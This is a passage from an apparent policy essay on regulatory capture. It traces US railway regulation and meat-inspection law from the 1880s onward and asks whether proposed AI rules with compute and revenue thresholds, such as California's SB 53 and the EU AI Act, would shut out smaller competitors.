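| Long-haul profit after the cut | 120 × $19 = $2,280 | $2,280 |
| Loss on short-haul freight | 0 | 300 × $1 = $300 |
| Result of the cut | gain of $280 | loss of $20 |

Under the rule, a railway that cuts its long-haul rate must give its captive customers the same cut, so it leaves the long-haul rate unchanged. Its rivals face the same choice, so long-haul rates can stay higher without any agreement between them. But the railway loses money when the rule first forces it to lower its short-haul rates, so its total profit may rise or fall.

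This explanation and Prager's make different predictions. If the Act had worked by supporting cartels, the lines whose private cartels had failed most often should have gained most. Gilligan and colleagues found no such pattern. Railways with higher returns on capital, a sign of captive customers, gained more, and those in states where farmers had more influence gained less. But there were only five groups of railways, so one unusual region could produce much of that result. The conclusions of the published version, *The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1990), are also more tentative. Its abstract reports that the ICC's early rulings took away some of the railways' gains, in a way that is inconsistent with the short-haul rule being an important part of early regulation.

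A more general problem is that a share price responds to the difference between what happened and what investors had expected. Suppose a railway share would be worth $100 with no law, $94 under a mild law and $80 under a harsh one, and investors are sure one of the two laws will pass but think them equally likely. The share trades at $87. When Congress passes the mild law, it rises to $94, a gain of 8 per cent, although the railway would have been better off with no law. Investors in 1886 had reason to fear Reagan's bill. The *Wabash* ruling also freed railways from state control of interstate rates, which was good news for investors whatever Congress did next.

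In *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, Binder (1985) examined twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that share-price tests had surprisingly little power to detect any effect, because investors had usually anticipated the changes. The share prices still make it hard to believe that the Act was a disaster for the railways, but they don't show whether the railways had wanted it.

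### The *Trans-Missouri* ruling and the Elkins Act

After 1887 the railways kept asking for legal pools. In 1894 the House passed a bill to allow them under ICC supervision. Some shippers supported it because they too were tired of unstable rates, but the bill died in the Senate. Meanwhile, railways joined rate associations, which set common rates without dividing the traffic.

The Supreme Court ended that in March 1897. Eighteen western railways had formed the Trans-Missouri Freight Association, and the Justice Department sued them under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. The railways argued that the Act did not apply to an industry with its own regulator and that their rates were reasonable. The Court ruled five to four that the Act applied and that reasonable rates were no defence. Nobody in the industry had wanted this, and it left railways with fewer legal ways to limit competition than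 they had before federal regulation. Many turned to mergers and buying one another's shares. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's track.

Two of the Court's rulings in the same year, 1897, stripped the ICC of much of its power, and many of the old abuses returned, according to the encyclopedia entry *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)*. Railways had fought and won both cases. If Prager is right that such rulings lowered railway share prices, the companies were winning cases that cost their shareholders money. A railway could still have reason to fight, because it would want to escape orders that bound it while benefiting when the ICC restrained its rivals.

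Rebates were among the abuses that returned, and by 1900 they were a burden to the railways that paid them. A large shipper could threaten to take its freight to another line, and one was usually available. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Elkins Act* says the Pennsylvania Railroad championed a law against rebates and urged Senator Stephen Elkins of West Virginia to introduce the bill. Kolko traced the draft to the Pennsylvania's lawyers, while dwkcommentaries' *Federal Regulation of Railroads During U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt’s First Term (1901-1905)* (2014) names the railway's president as the drafter. Elkins was a friend of the industry and had owned a coal railway. In February 1903 the Senate passed his bill unanimously and the House passed it by 250 votes to 6.

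The Act made any departure from a published rate a crime, both for the railway that gave a rebate and for the shipper who took it. Kolko's account fits this Act very well. After private restraint failed, the railways asked for a federal law to replace it, and they largely wrote the one they got. According to dwkcommentaries, critics were complaining by late 1904 that the Act had reduced rebates but made collusion on rates easier. A railway could no longer secretly undercut the others, and everyone could see an open cut at once.

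But the losers were companies such as Standard Oil and the big Chicago meatpackers, which had been strong enough to demand rebates. Their smaller competitors, which had been paying the full rate, were now on equal terms with them. In 1907 a federal judge fined Standard Oil's Indiana company more than $29 million under the Elkins Act, though a higher court overturned the fine. The Act gave the railways what they wanted, but small oil refiners had been asking for the same thing since 1876. It is therefore a doubtful case of capture, even though it is clear who wrote it.

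The economist Robert Harbeson reviewed Kolko's argument, without collecting new data, in "Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916: Conspiracy or Public Interest?" (1967). He did not deny that railways had often advocated regulation, but he denied that this put the laws at odds with the public interest. Kolko had written as if competition would have served shippers well without federal regulation. In an industry with high fixed costs, competition brought rate wars in some places and monopoly prices in others, so shippers could want stable and equal rates too. Harbeson's argument is persuasive about rebates but less so about pools, which kept the Chicago grain rate well above what competition would have allowed.

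### The Hepburn and Mann-Elkins Acts

The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the ICC set a lower maximum rate when a shipper complained and the Commission found the existing rate unreasonable, a power the courts had denied it. The Act also brought oil pipelines under the Commission's authority and let it prescribe how railways kept their accounts. President Theodore Roosevelt, shippers' associations and farmers wanted the law. The railways paid for a large publicity campaign against it, led by Samuel Spencer of the Southern Railway.

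Kolko gave more weight to the exceptions. Alexander Cassatt, president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, had said that the government should be able to correct unreasonable rates, and other executives objected less to regulation than to the lack of a strong right of appeal. Kolko was right that the industry was divided and that its allies in the Senate worked hard on the appeal clauses. Still, the Senate passed the bill by 71 votes to 3 although most railways opposed it, and shippers gained the most from it.

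Executives soon came to accept regulation in principle while complaining about its results. William Brown of the New York Central told Roosevelt in 1907 that he favoured federal regulation "supplemented by state regulation", according to dwkcommentaries' *President Theodore Roosevelt and William C. Brown’s Interactions Regarding Railroad Regulation*. He also warned that investors thought the president and both parties were prejudiced against railways, that railway bonds had become almost impossible to sell except on ruinous terms, and that without higher rates the companies would have to spend less on improvements. His remarks can therefore be quoted to present him as either a supporter or a victim of regulation.

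In 1910 President Taft's administration proposed a bill that would have let railways agree on rates with the ICC's approval. This was close to what Fink and Adams had asked for thirty years earlier. Reformers in Congress removed that clause and added others that the railways disliked, and the bill became the Mann-Elkins Act. The Hepburn Act had let the ICC lower rates already in force. The Mann-Elkins Act also let the ICC suspend an increase before it took effect, and required the railway to prove that the increase was justified. Annenberg Classroom describes the two Acts together as giving the government control over railway rates.

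The ICC used the new power almost at once. Railways in the East and West asked for general rate increases in 1910, because wages and material prices were rising. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, appeared for the shippers and argued that better management could save the railways a million dollars a day. In 1911 the Commission refused the increases. It refused most of another request in the summer of 1914, but granted much of it in December, after war had broken out in Europe.

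In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin compared the railways' costs, rates and investment between 1897 and 1917 and argued that these refusals had starved a growing industry of capital. Traffic was increasing and the lines needed new track, stations and locomotives, but investors would not pay for them while costs rose and the ICC held rates down. In Martin's view, this is why the system broke down under the traffic of the First World War and the government had to take it over in December 1917. His account suggests that the railways had little control over the ICC.

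Martin sympathised with railway managers and sometimes accepted their complaints too readily. The railways earned record profits in 1916, and the shortage of freight cars in 1917 owed a lot to the sudden rush of war supplies to the Atlantic ports. But the refusals are not in dispute. They are strong evidence against Kolko for 1910 to 1914, because the railways asked the ICC for what mattered most to their profits and it refused. Kolko could still be right that the railways preferred the ICC to forty-eight state legislatures, but that would not mean they controlled it.

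### The Transportation Act of 1920

The government ran the railways for 26 months and lost money on them. When Congress was deciding how to return them to their owners, railway unions wanted public ownership, shippers wanted good service at low rates, and the owners of railway securities wanted a guaranteed profit. In *American Railroad Politics, 1914–1920* (1968), the historian K. Austin Kerr found that several organised interests competed and none got everything it wanted.

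The railways and their investors benefited from the result. The Transportation Act required the ICC to set rates that would let railways as a group earn a fair return, at first 5.5 to 6 per cent on the value of their property. It encouraged mergers and allowed pools with the ICC's approval, 33 years after Congress had banned them. The ICC could also set minimum rates, which let it stop price wars. In exchange, any railway that earned more than 6 per cent had to hand over half the excess, mostly to help weaker lines.

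Kolko argued that the Act completed what railway leaders had sought since the 1870s, and it does look like their programme. But it also reversed the policy of the previous fourteen years, and the collapse of 1917 was a major reason for the change. Congress had held rates down, seen the system fail and then decided it needed to keep the railways solvent. The companies' lobbying would have had much less effect in 1910. The fair return set out in the Act also helped the railways less than its supporters had hoped, since the industry as a whole usually earned less than that in the 1920s.

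### Whether regulation kept competitors out

The laws passed from 1887 to 1910 gave the ICC no control over who could build a railway. A new company needed a state charter, and some states required proof that the public needed the line, but it did not need the ICC's permission. The national network grew from about 150,000 miles of track in 1887 to a peak of about 254,000 in 1916. The ICC gained control over new lines only in 1920, when hardly anyone still wanted to build one. The Transportation Act of that year required a certificate that public convenience and necessity called for the line.

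The early railway laws are therefore weak evidence for Sacks and Gomez's fear that rules on AI would keep newcomers out. In Kolko's period the railways were trying to stop existing companies from undercutting one another, and a small railway was as likely as a large one to want that. The railway precedent better fits the worry about a cartel among the leading AI companies, but Congress and the courts refused to enforce the railways' cartel until 1920.

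The ICC did come to protect railways, as Olney predicted in 1892, but it took about forty years, longer than most people who cite Kolko suppose. Hazlett (2019) quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1952 that the railways' attitude to the Commission since 1935 had been one of "satisfaction, approbation, and confidence". Huntington thought the agency had come to depend on the railways for political support, and he wanted to abolish it. This is the slow capture of an existing agency that Bernstein described in 1955, and the dates fit his account well.

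The turning point came in the 1920s, when trucks began to take the railways' most profitable freight. A truck owner needed no track and very little capital, so thousands entered the business. Railways had already lobbied the states for the low weight limits that Stigler studied, and they also wanted trucks under federal control. So did the ICC and, eventually, the larger trucking companies. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 let the ICC control who could enter interstate trucking. Firms already operating could claim a licence, while a newcomer had to show that the public needed its service, usually against the objections of companies that already served the route.

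The Commission began to ease entry only in October 1979, according to the Cato Institute, and Congress opened the industry the next year. The economist Thomas Gale Moore counted more than 40,000 licensed carriers in 1990, over twice as many as in 1980, so the rule had kept many firms out. The railways had helped to extend their own regulator's power over a cheaper technology that was taking their customers. Critics who worry about open-weight AI models would find a much closer precedent in the law that extended that power than in anything Congress passed for the railways between 1887 and 1910.

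## Did the large meatpackers use inspection against small ones? The record from 1879 to the present

The railway laws mostly regulated prices. Meat inspection is closer to what Amodei has asked for, because it is a safety rule that officials enforce on the company's own premises, in an industry with a few giants and many small firms. The giants were the Chicago packers Armour, Swift and Morris, whose critics called them the Beef Trust. They wanted federal inspection, at least for exports, and they got the law of 1906 rewritten to suit them. There is much less evidence that the law drove small packers out of business. Economists have counted the plants that closed under a later safety rule, issued in 1996.

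### European bans and the government stamp

According to Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism*, Italy restricted imports of American pigs in 1879, and France and Germany had banned American pork by 1883. The governments cited hog cholera and trichinosis, which people catch from a parasite in undercooked pork. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. Newman, an economist attached to the libertarian Mises Institute, argues in *Playing the Defense* (2024), a history of the inspection laws, that the bans were protectionist, because European farmers and packers had first asked for tariffs. But he accepts that American pork carried both diseases.

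Exporters needed a government stamp because a buyer in Hamburg could not see the parasite and had little reason to trust a packer's word. Suppose buyers would pay 10 cents a pound for sound pork and nothing for infected pork, and one barrel in five is infected. If they can't tell which barrels are infected, they will offer at most 8 cents. A careful packer who spends 1 cent a pound on microscopes still gets 8 cents. A stamp that buyers trust raises the price to 10 cents, so it is worth having even if the packer pays for the inspection. No packer could solve the problem alone, since a foreign government could ban the whole country's pork over a few bad barrels.

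The Chicago packers were slow to support inspection. In 1883 Philip Armour invited a government scientist to inspect hogs at his plant, and in 1884 a lobbyist for the packers asked Congress for voluntary inspection of exports at the packers' own expense. But that same year Nelson Morris and the Chicago Live Stock Exchange lobbied against the Bureau of Animal Industry, a proposed federal agency that would quarantine diseased livestock. They called the veterinarians behind it "unscrupulous office-seekers". Congress created the Bureau anyway, and it later supplied the inspection stamp the packers came to value. By 1889 exports had fallen to $59 million.

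Armour's company then lobbied over the details of an inspection bill. The first version required inspectors to examine exports at the port and salted meat to have been in salt for sixty days. Armour sent a former state senator to Washington, who persuaded Congress to let inspectors work in Chicago and to limit the inspection of salted meat to exports bound for countries that demanded it. The bill became law in August 1890, but the Europeans kept their bans because nobody was inspecting the animals at slaughter. In March 1891 Congress passed a stricter law, under which inspectors examined animals for export both before and after slaughter. Packers selling to other American states could choose to have the same inspection. Kolko reports that Germany, France, Italy and three other countries lifted their bans within two years. By 1900 exports had recovered to $114 million.

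Taxpayers paid for the inspectors, and the Bureau sent most of them to the largest plants. Newman calls this a monopoly privilege. Packers with the stamp could charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more. The number of slaughtering and packing firms fell from 1,367 in 1889 to 1,080 in 1899. That fall is poor evidence of the subsidy's effect, because cheap refrigerated beef was taking customers from local slaughterhouses throughout those years and a severe depression began in 1893.

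Inspection also cost the large packers money, because they bore the loss when an inspector condemned a carcass. A small firm without an inspector could sell the same meat. Some of the large packers secretly sold condemned meat to Americans until Congress introduced penalties for it in 1895. Kolko adds that they complained that condemned animals were being sold to small houses that no inspector visited. By 1904 government inspectors examined 73 per cent of the animals the big packers killed, and those packers wanted their competitors to face the same scrutiny. Their motive was self-interested, but anyone worried about diseased meat would have wanted the same thing.

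### Local butchers against Chicago beef

In the 1880s small firms also used health fears against large ones. Once railway cars could keep meat cold, it was cheaper to slaughter cattle in Chicago and send only the meat east, because about half of a live steer is waste. The Chicago packers fought price wars against local butchers from New York to San Francisco, as Puckett recounts. Retail meat prices fell by 6 to 8 per cent a year between 1883 and 1889, and the butchers began to warn customers that Chicago beef was diseased.

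*The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) argues that this hostility helps explain both the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Local slaughterhouses were losing their trade, and farmers feared the power of the few companies that bought their cattle. *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law, 2024), a survey of research on the period's laws, reports that the farmers expected inspectors to show that western cattle were healthy, while the slaughterhouses expected them to confirm that Chicago beef was unhealthy.

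In 1889 the butchers also asked twenty state legislatures to require the inspection of live animals before slaughter. Chicago beef arrived already slaughtered, so it could not have met such a rule. Armour challenged the laws that passed, and in 1890 the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's. The butchers, who were small firms, made a clearer attempt to shut out a competitor through inspection than any the large packers made. Dairy farmers had already won a federal tax of two cents a pound on oleomargarine, a cheap butter substitute that the packers made from animal fat.

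Libecap doubted that the beef was dangerous. Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* quotes his finding that there was "no evidence of a major health issue at that time over beef consumption". He also thought that the packers had invested too much in their plants to risk selling bad meat. But a packer's reputation protects customers only if they can connect an illness with the meat that caused it. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode disagreed with Libecap in *Arresting Contagion* (2015). As Law summarises their evidence, the major packers frequently sold diseased meat, and customers could rarely tell. The secret sales of condemned carcasses also support their account.

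Libecap's and Kolko's accounts are more compatible than they seem. Exports explain why the large packers accepted inspection in 1891, and the butchers and farmers help explain why Congress was so ready to vote for it. But since the large packers and their enemies both wanted the law, it is hard to say that either side imposed it on the other.

### *The Jungle* and the law of 1906

Upton Sinclair, a young socialist, went to Chicago in late 1904 to write about the packers' workers for the newspaper *Appeal to Reason*. His novel *The Jungle*, which came out as a book in February 1906, follows an immigrant family that the stockyards ruin. Sinclair said he had aimed at the public's heart and hit its stomach by accident. Readers mostly noticed a few pages about diseased animals and poisoned rats in the meat, and meat sales fell.

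In March the Department of Agriculture investigated its own inspectors in Chicago. In its report, the Department mostly cleared them, blamed a lack of money for the gaps in inspection and accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact". The Department had its own reputation to protect, so President Roosevelt sent two outsiders, the labour commissioner Charles Neill and the reformer James Reynolds. They described rotten wooden tables and meat lying on floors where workers spat. Neither man knew the trade, and a later hearing showed that ordinary slaughtering had shocked them as much as dirt had. Their inexperience weakens their report, but it doesn't account for the spitting they described.

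In May Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana introduced a bill to make inspection compulsory for all meat crossing a state line. It let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules for the plants, charged the packers for the inspectors and required a date on every can. The Senate passed it on 25 May without opposition.

The packers had stronger allies in the House. James Wadsworth, a New York rancher, chaired the Committee on Agriculture, and William Lorimer of Chicago sat on it. Lorimer vowed that the committee would never approve Beveridge's bill, "not if Little Willie can help it". Roosevelt had been holding back the Neill-Reynolds report as a threat, and on 4 June he sent it to Congress. Wadsworth held hearings and introduced a substitute bill. He and Roosevelt quarrelled over it in mid-June, and the two chambers were deadlocked for about a week before the Senate gave way on most points.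 Roosevelt signed the law on 30 June.

Foreign orders were collapsing while Congress debated the law. Klein quotes the writer Deborah Blum, who thinks the packers agreed to it only after contracts began to disappear. On that view, they wanted the stamp in 1906 for much the same reason as in 1891, but this time they also had to win back American customers.

### Fees, dates and the courts

Thomas Wilson, the general manager of Morris & Co., spoke for the large packers at the hearings. He accepted nearly everything Neill and Reynolds had recommended, including sanitary rules, and did not object to re-inspecting old cans. The packers would also have accepted a ban on every chemical preservative except saltpetre. Wilson said the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". The packers also opposed putting dates on cans, because they thought customers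 would refuse an old can even if the meat was still good.

Wadsworth's substitute removed both requirements. It also gave packers a broad right to challenge the Department's decisions in court, which would have let them delay orders they disliked. Roosevelt objected strongly, and the House dropped the clause.

| | Beveridge's bill | Wadsworth's substitute | The Act of 1906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for inspection | The packers | The Treasury | The Treasury |
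| Dates on cans | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Broad right of appeal to the courts | No | Yes | No |

Congress set aside $3 million a year for inspection, when it had never before spent more than $800,000. Beveridge protested that an industry that gained so much from inspection should pay for it. He was right that taxpayers were covering a cost of the packers' business. But public funding did not put small packers at a disadvantage. A fee on each animal would have cost a small inspected plant about as much per carcass as it cost Armour, so public funding saved both about the same amount per carcass. If the large packers had mainly wanted to burden their rivals, a heavy flat fee for each plant would have served them better.

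### Kolko's reading and its critics

Kolko thought historians had misunderstood the episode and that the big packers were "warm friends of regulation, especially when it primarily affected their innumerable small competitors". In March 1906, before Beveridge had a bill, J. Ogden Armour wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that inspection "puts the stamp of legitimacy and honesty" on a packer's product. George Perkins told his partner, the banker J. P. Morgan, that the law would give the packers a government certificate to use worldwide. When the Secretary of Agriculture promised the packers in August the most rigid inspection on earth, the minutes recorded "loud applause".

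Kolko's most effective source is Sinclair himself, who wrote that federal inspection had been established "at the packers' request" and that the public paid for it "for the benefit of the packers". This was largely true of 1891. But Sinclair was attacking the system that existed before the new law. He complained that inspectors certified clean meat for foreigners while Americans ate what was left, and he wanted a stricter law and city-owned slaughterhouses. His remark shows that a critic of the packers knew where inspection came from, but it isn't evidence of who wanted the changes of 1906. Sinclair is also an odd source to rely on, since even Roosevelt thought three quarters of what he said was false.

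Kolko claims that the large packers asked for inspection, that they shaped the bill, and that the law hurt small packers. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them could be true without the others.

It is well established that the packers asked for inspection of exports in 1890 and 1891. It is much less clear that they asked for inspection in 1906. James Harvey Young's *Pure Food* (1989), the standard history of the 1906 food laws, gives more weight to public alarm and to the packers' resistance. Wade, in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, distrusts the novel as a description of the stockyards but credits the reaction to it with forcing Congress to act. Even Newman, who thinks the law was a privilege for big business, says Kolko went too far. He finds that others proposed the law, that the packers approved of it only after changing it, and that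 they never lobbied for a government-enforced cartel.

I would not be hard to reconcile these accounts if Kolko had written only about 1891.

The packers clearly shaped the bill. Wadsworth and Lorimer drafted the substitute with help from Swift and from Wilson of Morris & Co., and the packers avoided paying inspection fees and putting dates on their cans. But the packers lost the right of appeal, and the law gave officials power over conditions inside the plants, which the Act of 1891 had not done.

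Mary Yeager's *Competition and Regulation* (1981) bears on another part of Kolko's thesis, that business turned to Washington because private agreements had failed. The packers' agreements did fail in the 1890s. A pool formed in 1891 broke down when a new firm, Cudahy, undercut it. The packers brought Cudahy into the next pool, but another newcomer refused to join, and by May 1896 that pool had collapsed too. But in 1903 Armour, Swift and Morris set up a jointly owned company, National Packing, which lasted until 1912. So in 1906 they could cooperate privately and had less need for government help to do it. Yeager also traces their size to refrigerated cars and a national network of branch warehouses, which they had built long before inspection became compulsory.

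### Whether the 1906 Act hurt small packers

The Act exempted many of the smallest slaughterers. It did not apply to meat sold within one state, farmers who killed animals on their own farms, or retail butchers supplying their customers. Kolko notes that even in 1944 federal law covered only 68 per cent of the country's meat. A small packer who sold locally could avoid the cost of inspection, and Wilson complained at the hearings that uninspected firms had "a tremendous advantage". The law may even have helped those firms by raising their larger rivals' costs.

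The packers at risk were those big enough to sell across a state line but too small to rebuild easily. One packer testified in 1910 that the rules required separate machines for products that a small plant had made on one. Small firms also complained that inspectors condemned cheap meat that was safe to eat. A commission of doctors and veterinarians agreed that several rules could be loosened without endangering health.

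The supply of inspectors may have mattered more than these costs. Once inspection was compulsory, a plant without an inspector could not sell to other states. If the Department of Agriculture judged a firm too small to justify an inspector, the firm had to give up that trade. A trade journal warned in September 1906 that officials now had "the power to ruin these smaller concerns". Free inspection could therefore work like a licence, which the government could refuse even to a clean plant.

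Newman writes that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. But his figure comes from a trade journal, and it is hard to reconcile with Kolko's, which shows the total number of packing companies rising by 52 per cent between 1899 and 1909. Both could be correct if hundreds of small packers stopped selling to other states but kept selling within their own. That would have hurt them, though much less than bankruptcy. Newman also reports that the Department inspected more plants after the Act than before it, which makes a fall of two thirds harder to believe.

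The industry's estimate of the cost to customers is also suspect. Packers claimed that the law added three to five cents to a pound of meat, roughly a quarter of the price. Three cents a pound comes to $30 million on every billion pounds, ten times the whole inspection budget. Packers also had to pay for new drains and machinery, but they had a strong incentive to blame the government for high prices.

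Newman's other evidence is that the large packers prospered. Armour's profit rose from 6 per cent of its net worth in 1906 to over 9 per cent in 1910. But *The Jungle* was published in 1906, so almost any later year would look good by comparison. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 per cent in 1908 to 69 per cent in 1919, when wartime orders had multiplied exports. By 1929 it had fallen to 58 per cent, although the Act was still in force. These shares also exclude meat that was not federally inspected.

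The Act did not restore the packers' exports, even if they had hoped it would. Exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, and recovered only because of the war.

The Act probably burdened some small interstate packers more than large ones. Nobody has shown that it closed many of them, or that it made the industry more concentrated for long. As Law points out, a gain for the large packers would not prove capture.

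### The decree of 1920 and the Act of 1921

Whatever influence the packers had over inspection did not protect them from other parts of the government. In 1917, as food prices soared, President Wilson ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate them. Cattle ranchers wanted higher prices for their animals, and grocers feared that the packers would move into their business. In 1920 the attorney general pressed the large packers into a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. They had to sell their stockyards, stop dealing in various non-meat foods, and stay out of retail shops.

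The Packers and Stockyards Act followed in 1921, banning unfair and discriminatory practices in the trade and placing the stockyards under the Secretary of Agriculture. The packers resisted the decree in court for over a decade, until the Supreme Court ordered them to comply in 1932. So they could delay rules they opposed but not prevent them, and smaller businesses were again using the law against larger ones.

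Market changes hurt the large packers more than the decree did. Meat exports dropped from $698 million in 1919 to $157 million in 1921, and Armour lost 15 per cent of its net worth in a single year. Refrigerated trucks then made it practical to slaughter animals near the farms, and grocery chains began to buy directly from small packers. Inspection did not keep these competitors out. After the Second World War, most of the old Chicago companies failed or were sold to other firms.

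The industry is now more concentrated than it was in Armour's day. Four companies slaughter about 85 per cent of America's grain-fed cattle, up from 36 per cent in 1980. Much of that increase came in the 1980s and early 1990s, well after one major tightening of the safety rules and before the next. Very large plants with low costs per animal explain the increase better than inspection does.

### Small plants after 1967 and 1996

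The Wholesome Meat Act of 1967 closed the largest gap in the 1906 law. It required states to inspect meat sold within their borders to a standard at least equal to the federal one, or let federal inspectors do it. Small local plants had the most to change. Ollinger and Mueller (2003) wrote in *Managing for Safer Food* that they knew of no earlier study of how food safety rules affected the survival of plants, so there is no reliable estimate of how many small plants closed in the few years after the act.

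They could measure what the rules cost in a later period, the years before 1996, when cleaning and process controls made up about 0.5 per cent of a plant's costs, or 0.6 cents per pound of beef. The share was about the same in large and small plants, which counts against the theory that such rules always burden small firms more. But large slaughter plants that neglected these tasks were more likely to close, while small ones that did so were less likely to. Skimping on hygiene therefore seems to have helped small slaughterhouses survive, which suggests that full compliance was a real strain on them.

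In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued a rule after an *E. coli* outbreak at Jack in the Box restaurants had killed four children. Every plant had to identify the points where its meat could become contaminated, set limits for each (a cooking temperature, for example), check that they were met and keep records. Plants also had to test for bacteria. The main requirements took effect in January 1998 for plants with over 500 workers, a year later for smaller ones, and in January 2000 for those with fewer than ten workers or under $2.5 million in sales.

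Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, counted the federally inspected plants that slaughtered cattle, pigs and other red-meat animals:

| Size of plant | Plants in 1996 | Closed, 1993–96 | Closed, 1996–2000 | Opened, 1993–96 | Opened, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 609 | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
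| Small | 247 | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large | 64 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0% |

Closures of very small plants rose sharply, but so did openings. Both may have risen partly because the later period was up to a year longer. If it lasted a full four years, the closure rate for very small plants rose only from about 4.2 to 5 per cent a year, and the rate for small plants fell. The number of very small plants dropped by 30 in the first period and by 42 in the second, so the yearly decline changed little.

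After allowing for differences such as plant age and local competition, Muth and her co-authors found that very small plants were 35 per cent more likely to close than large ones, and small plants 55 per cent more likely. The difference between those two figures was not statistically significant. Their model explained little of why some plants closed and others did not, and some plants that seemed to close may have switched to state inspection. Small plants had also closed more often than large ones before the rule, so this comparison cannot show how much the rule added to the gap.

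In a later study, Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007) dealt with that problem by comparing plant closures before, during and after the introduction of the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points rule. They found that small and very small meat plants were more likely to close while the rule was taking effect than before it, but less likely afterwards. The rule may have led plants that were already struggling to close sooner. It had little effect on closures of small poultry plants during those years, but perhaps some later.

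Interviews suggest that the burden fell somewhat more heavily on smaller plants. Muth (2002) reports that large processing plants added about 35,000 hours of work a year, or 2 per cent of their total. Smaller plants typically gave an existing employee one or two more hours of work a day, which is between 2.5 and 5 per cent of the total in a plant where five people work eight-hour days. Small plants also made many different products, each of which needed its own safety plan, and some plants stopped making seasonal and ethnic foods rather than write plans for them. Sacks makes a similar complaint on behalf of small suppliers of custom AI models.

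Muth found that the total number of federally inspected meat and poultry plants, including those that only process meat, stayed fairly stable. A booming economy probably hid some of the rule's cost, and the Department that wrote it paid for the research. Still, the predictions that the rule would wipe out small plants were wrong.

### What the rules did for safety

The early inspectors examined animals and carcasses mainly by eye. They could find a tumour or an abscess but not bacteria, and in 1902 the government began to give up the microscopic search for the pork parasite. The 1906 Act imposed sanitary standards on plants that had never had to meet any, but there is no good estimate of how much illness it prevented.

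The Bureau of Animal Industry's campaigns against livestock disease have a stronger record. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that getting rid of Texas fever, which cattle catch from ticks, brought benefits worth 9 to 20 times the cost, and that for foot-and-mouth disease the benefits were as much as 40 times the cost. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call Olmstead and Rhode's book "unabashedly upbeat" about regulation. The estimates are also of little use for judging slaughterhouse inspection, because the gains came largely from controlling the movement of cattle and destroying sick animals. Bovine tuberculosis, which people could catch, became much rarer in the 1920s and 1930s through a similar campaign, in which taxpayers compensated cattle owners.

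Ollinger and Mueller estimated that the 1996 rule cost plants about 1.1 per cent of their expenses, or 1.2 cents per pound of beef. That is more than seven times what the Department had first predicted, but less than half of the expected saving in health costs. The saving depends on the assumption, which they did not test, that the rule would reduce food poisoning by 20 per cent. If the benefits are proportional to the number of illnesses prevented, a reduction of less than 10 per cent would cover the rule's cost.

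## Would the proposed AI rules keep competitors out?

A safety rule mainly burdens the firms it covers. The meat law of 1906 didn't cover local butchers, but it burdened small plants that sold across state lines. Most AI laws and bills define the firms they cover by the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and by money, usually the developer's yearly revenue.

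A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, so a small company can see at once that a rule with a compute threshold doesn't apply to it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended such thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for models that deserve closer study. Sara Hooker, who then led research at Gomez's company Cohere, argued that year that computation is a poor guide to danger because small models keep outperforming larger ones.

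### Whom the rules cover

Under California's SB 53, anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious incidents. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it praised the exemptions for start-ups. This slightly overstates them, because a start-up that crossed the compute threshold would still have to publish the report and disclose serious incidents.

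The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold.

A revenue test exempts start-ups with little revenue, even very rich ones. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft of June 2026, was aimed at developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell.

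The same sponsors closed that gap in July with the FRONTIER Act, which has three tiers. Any developer above the compute line would have to disclose information about its models and report incidents. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the second tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and adds a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The third starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and would put about five companies under continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. A company in the second tier spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so even a $10 million audit would add at most about 3 per cent to that spending.

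The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Money test |
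|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue for the fuller duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue for the main duties |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Federal draft leaked in October 2026 | 10²⁵ | $500 million revenue separates the two tiers |

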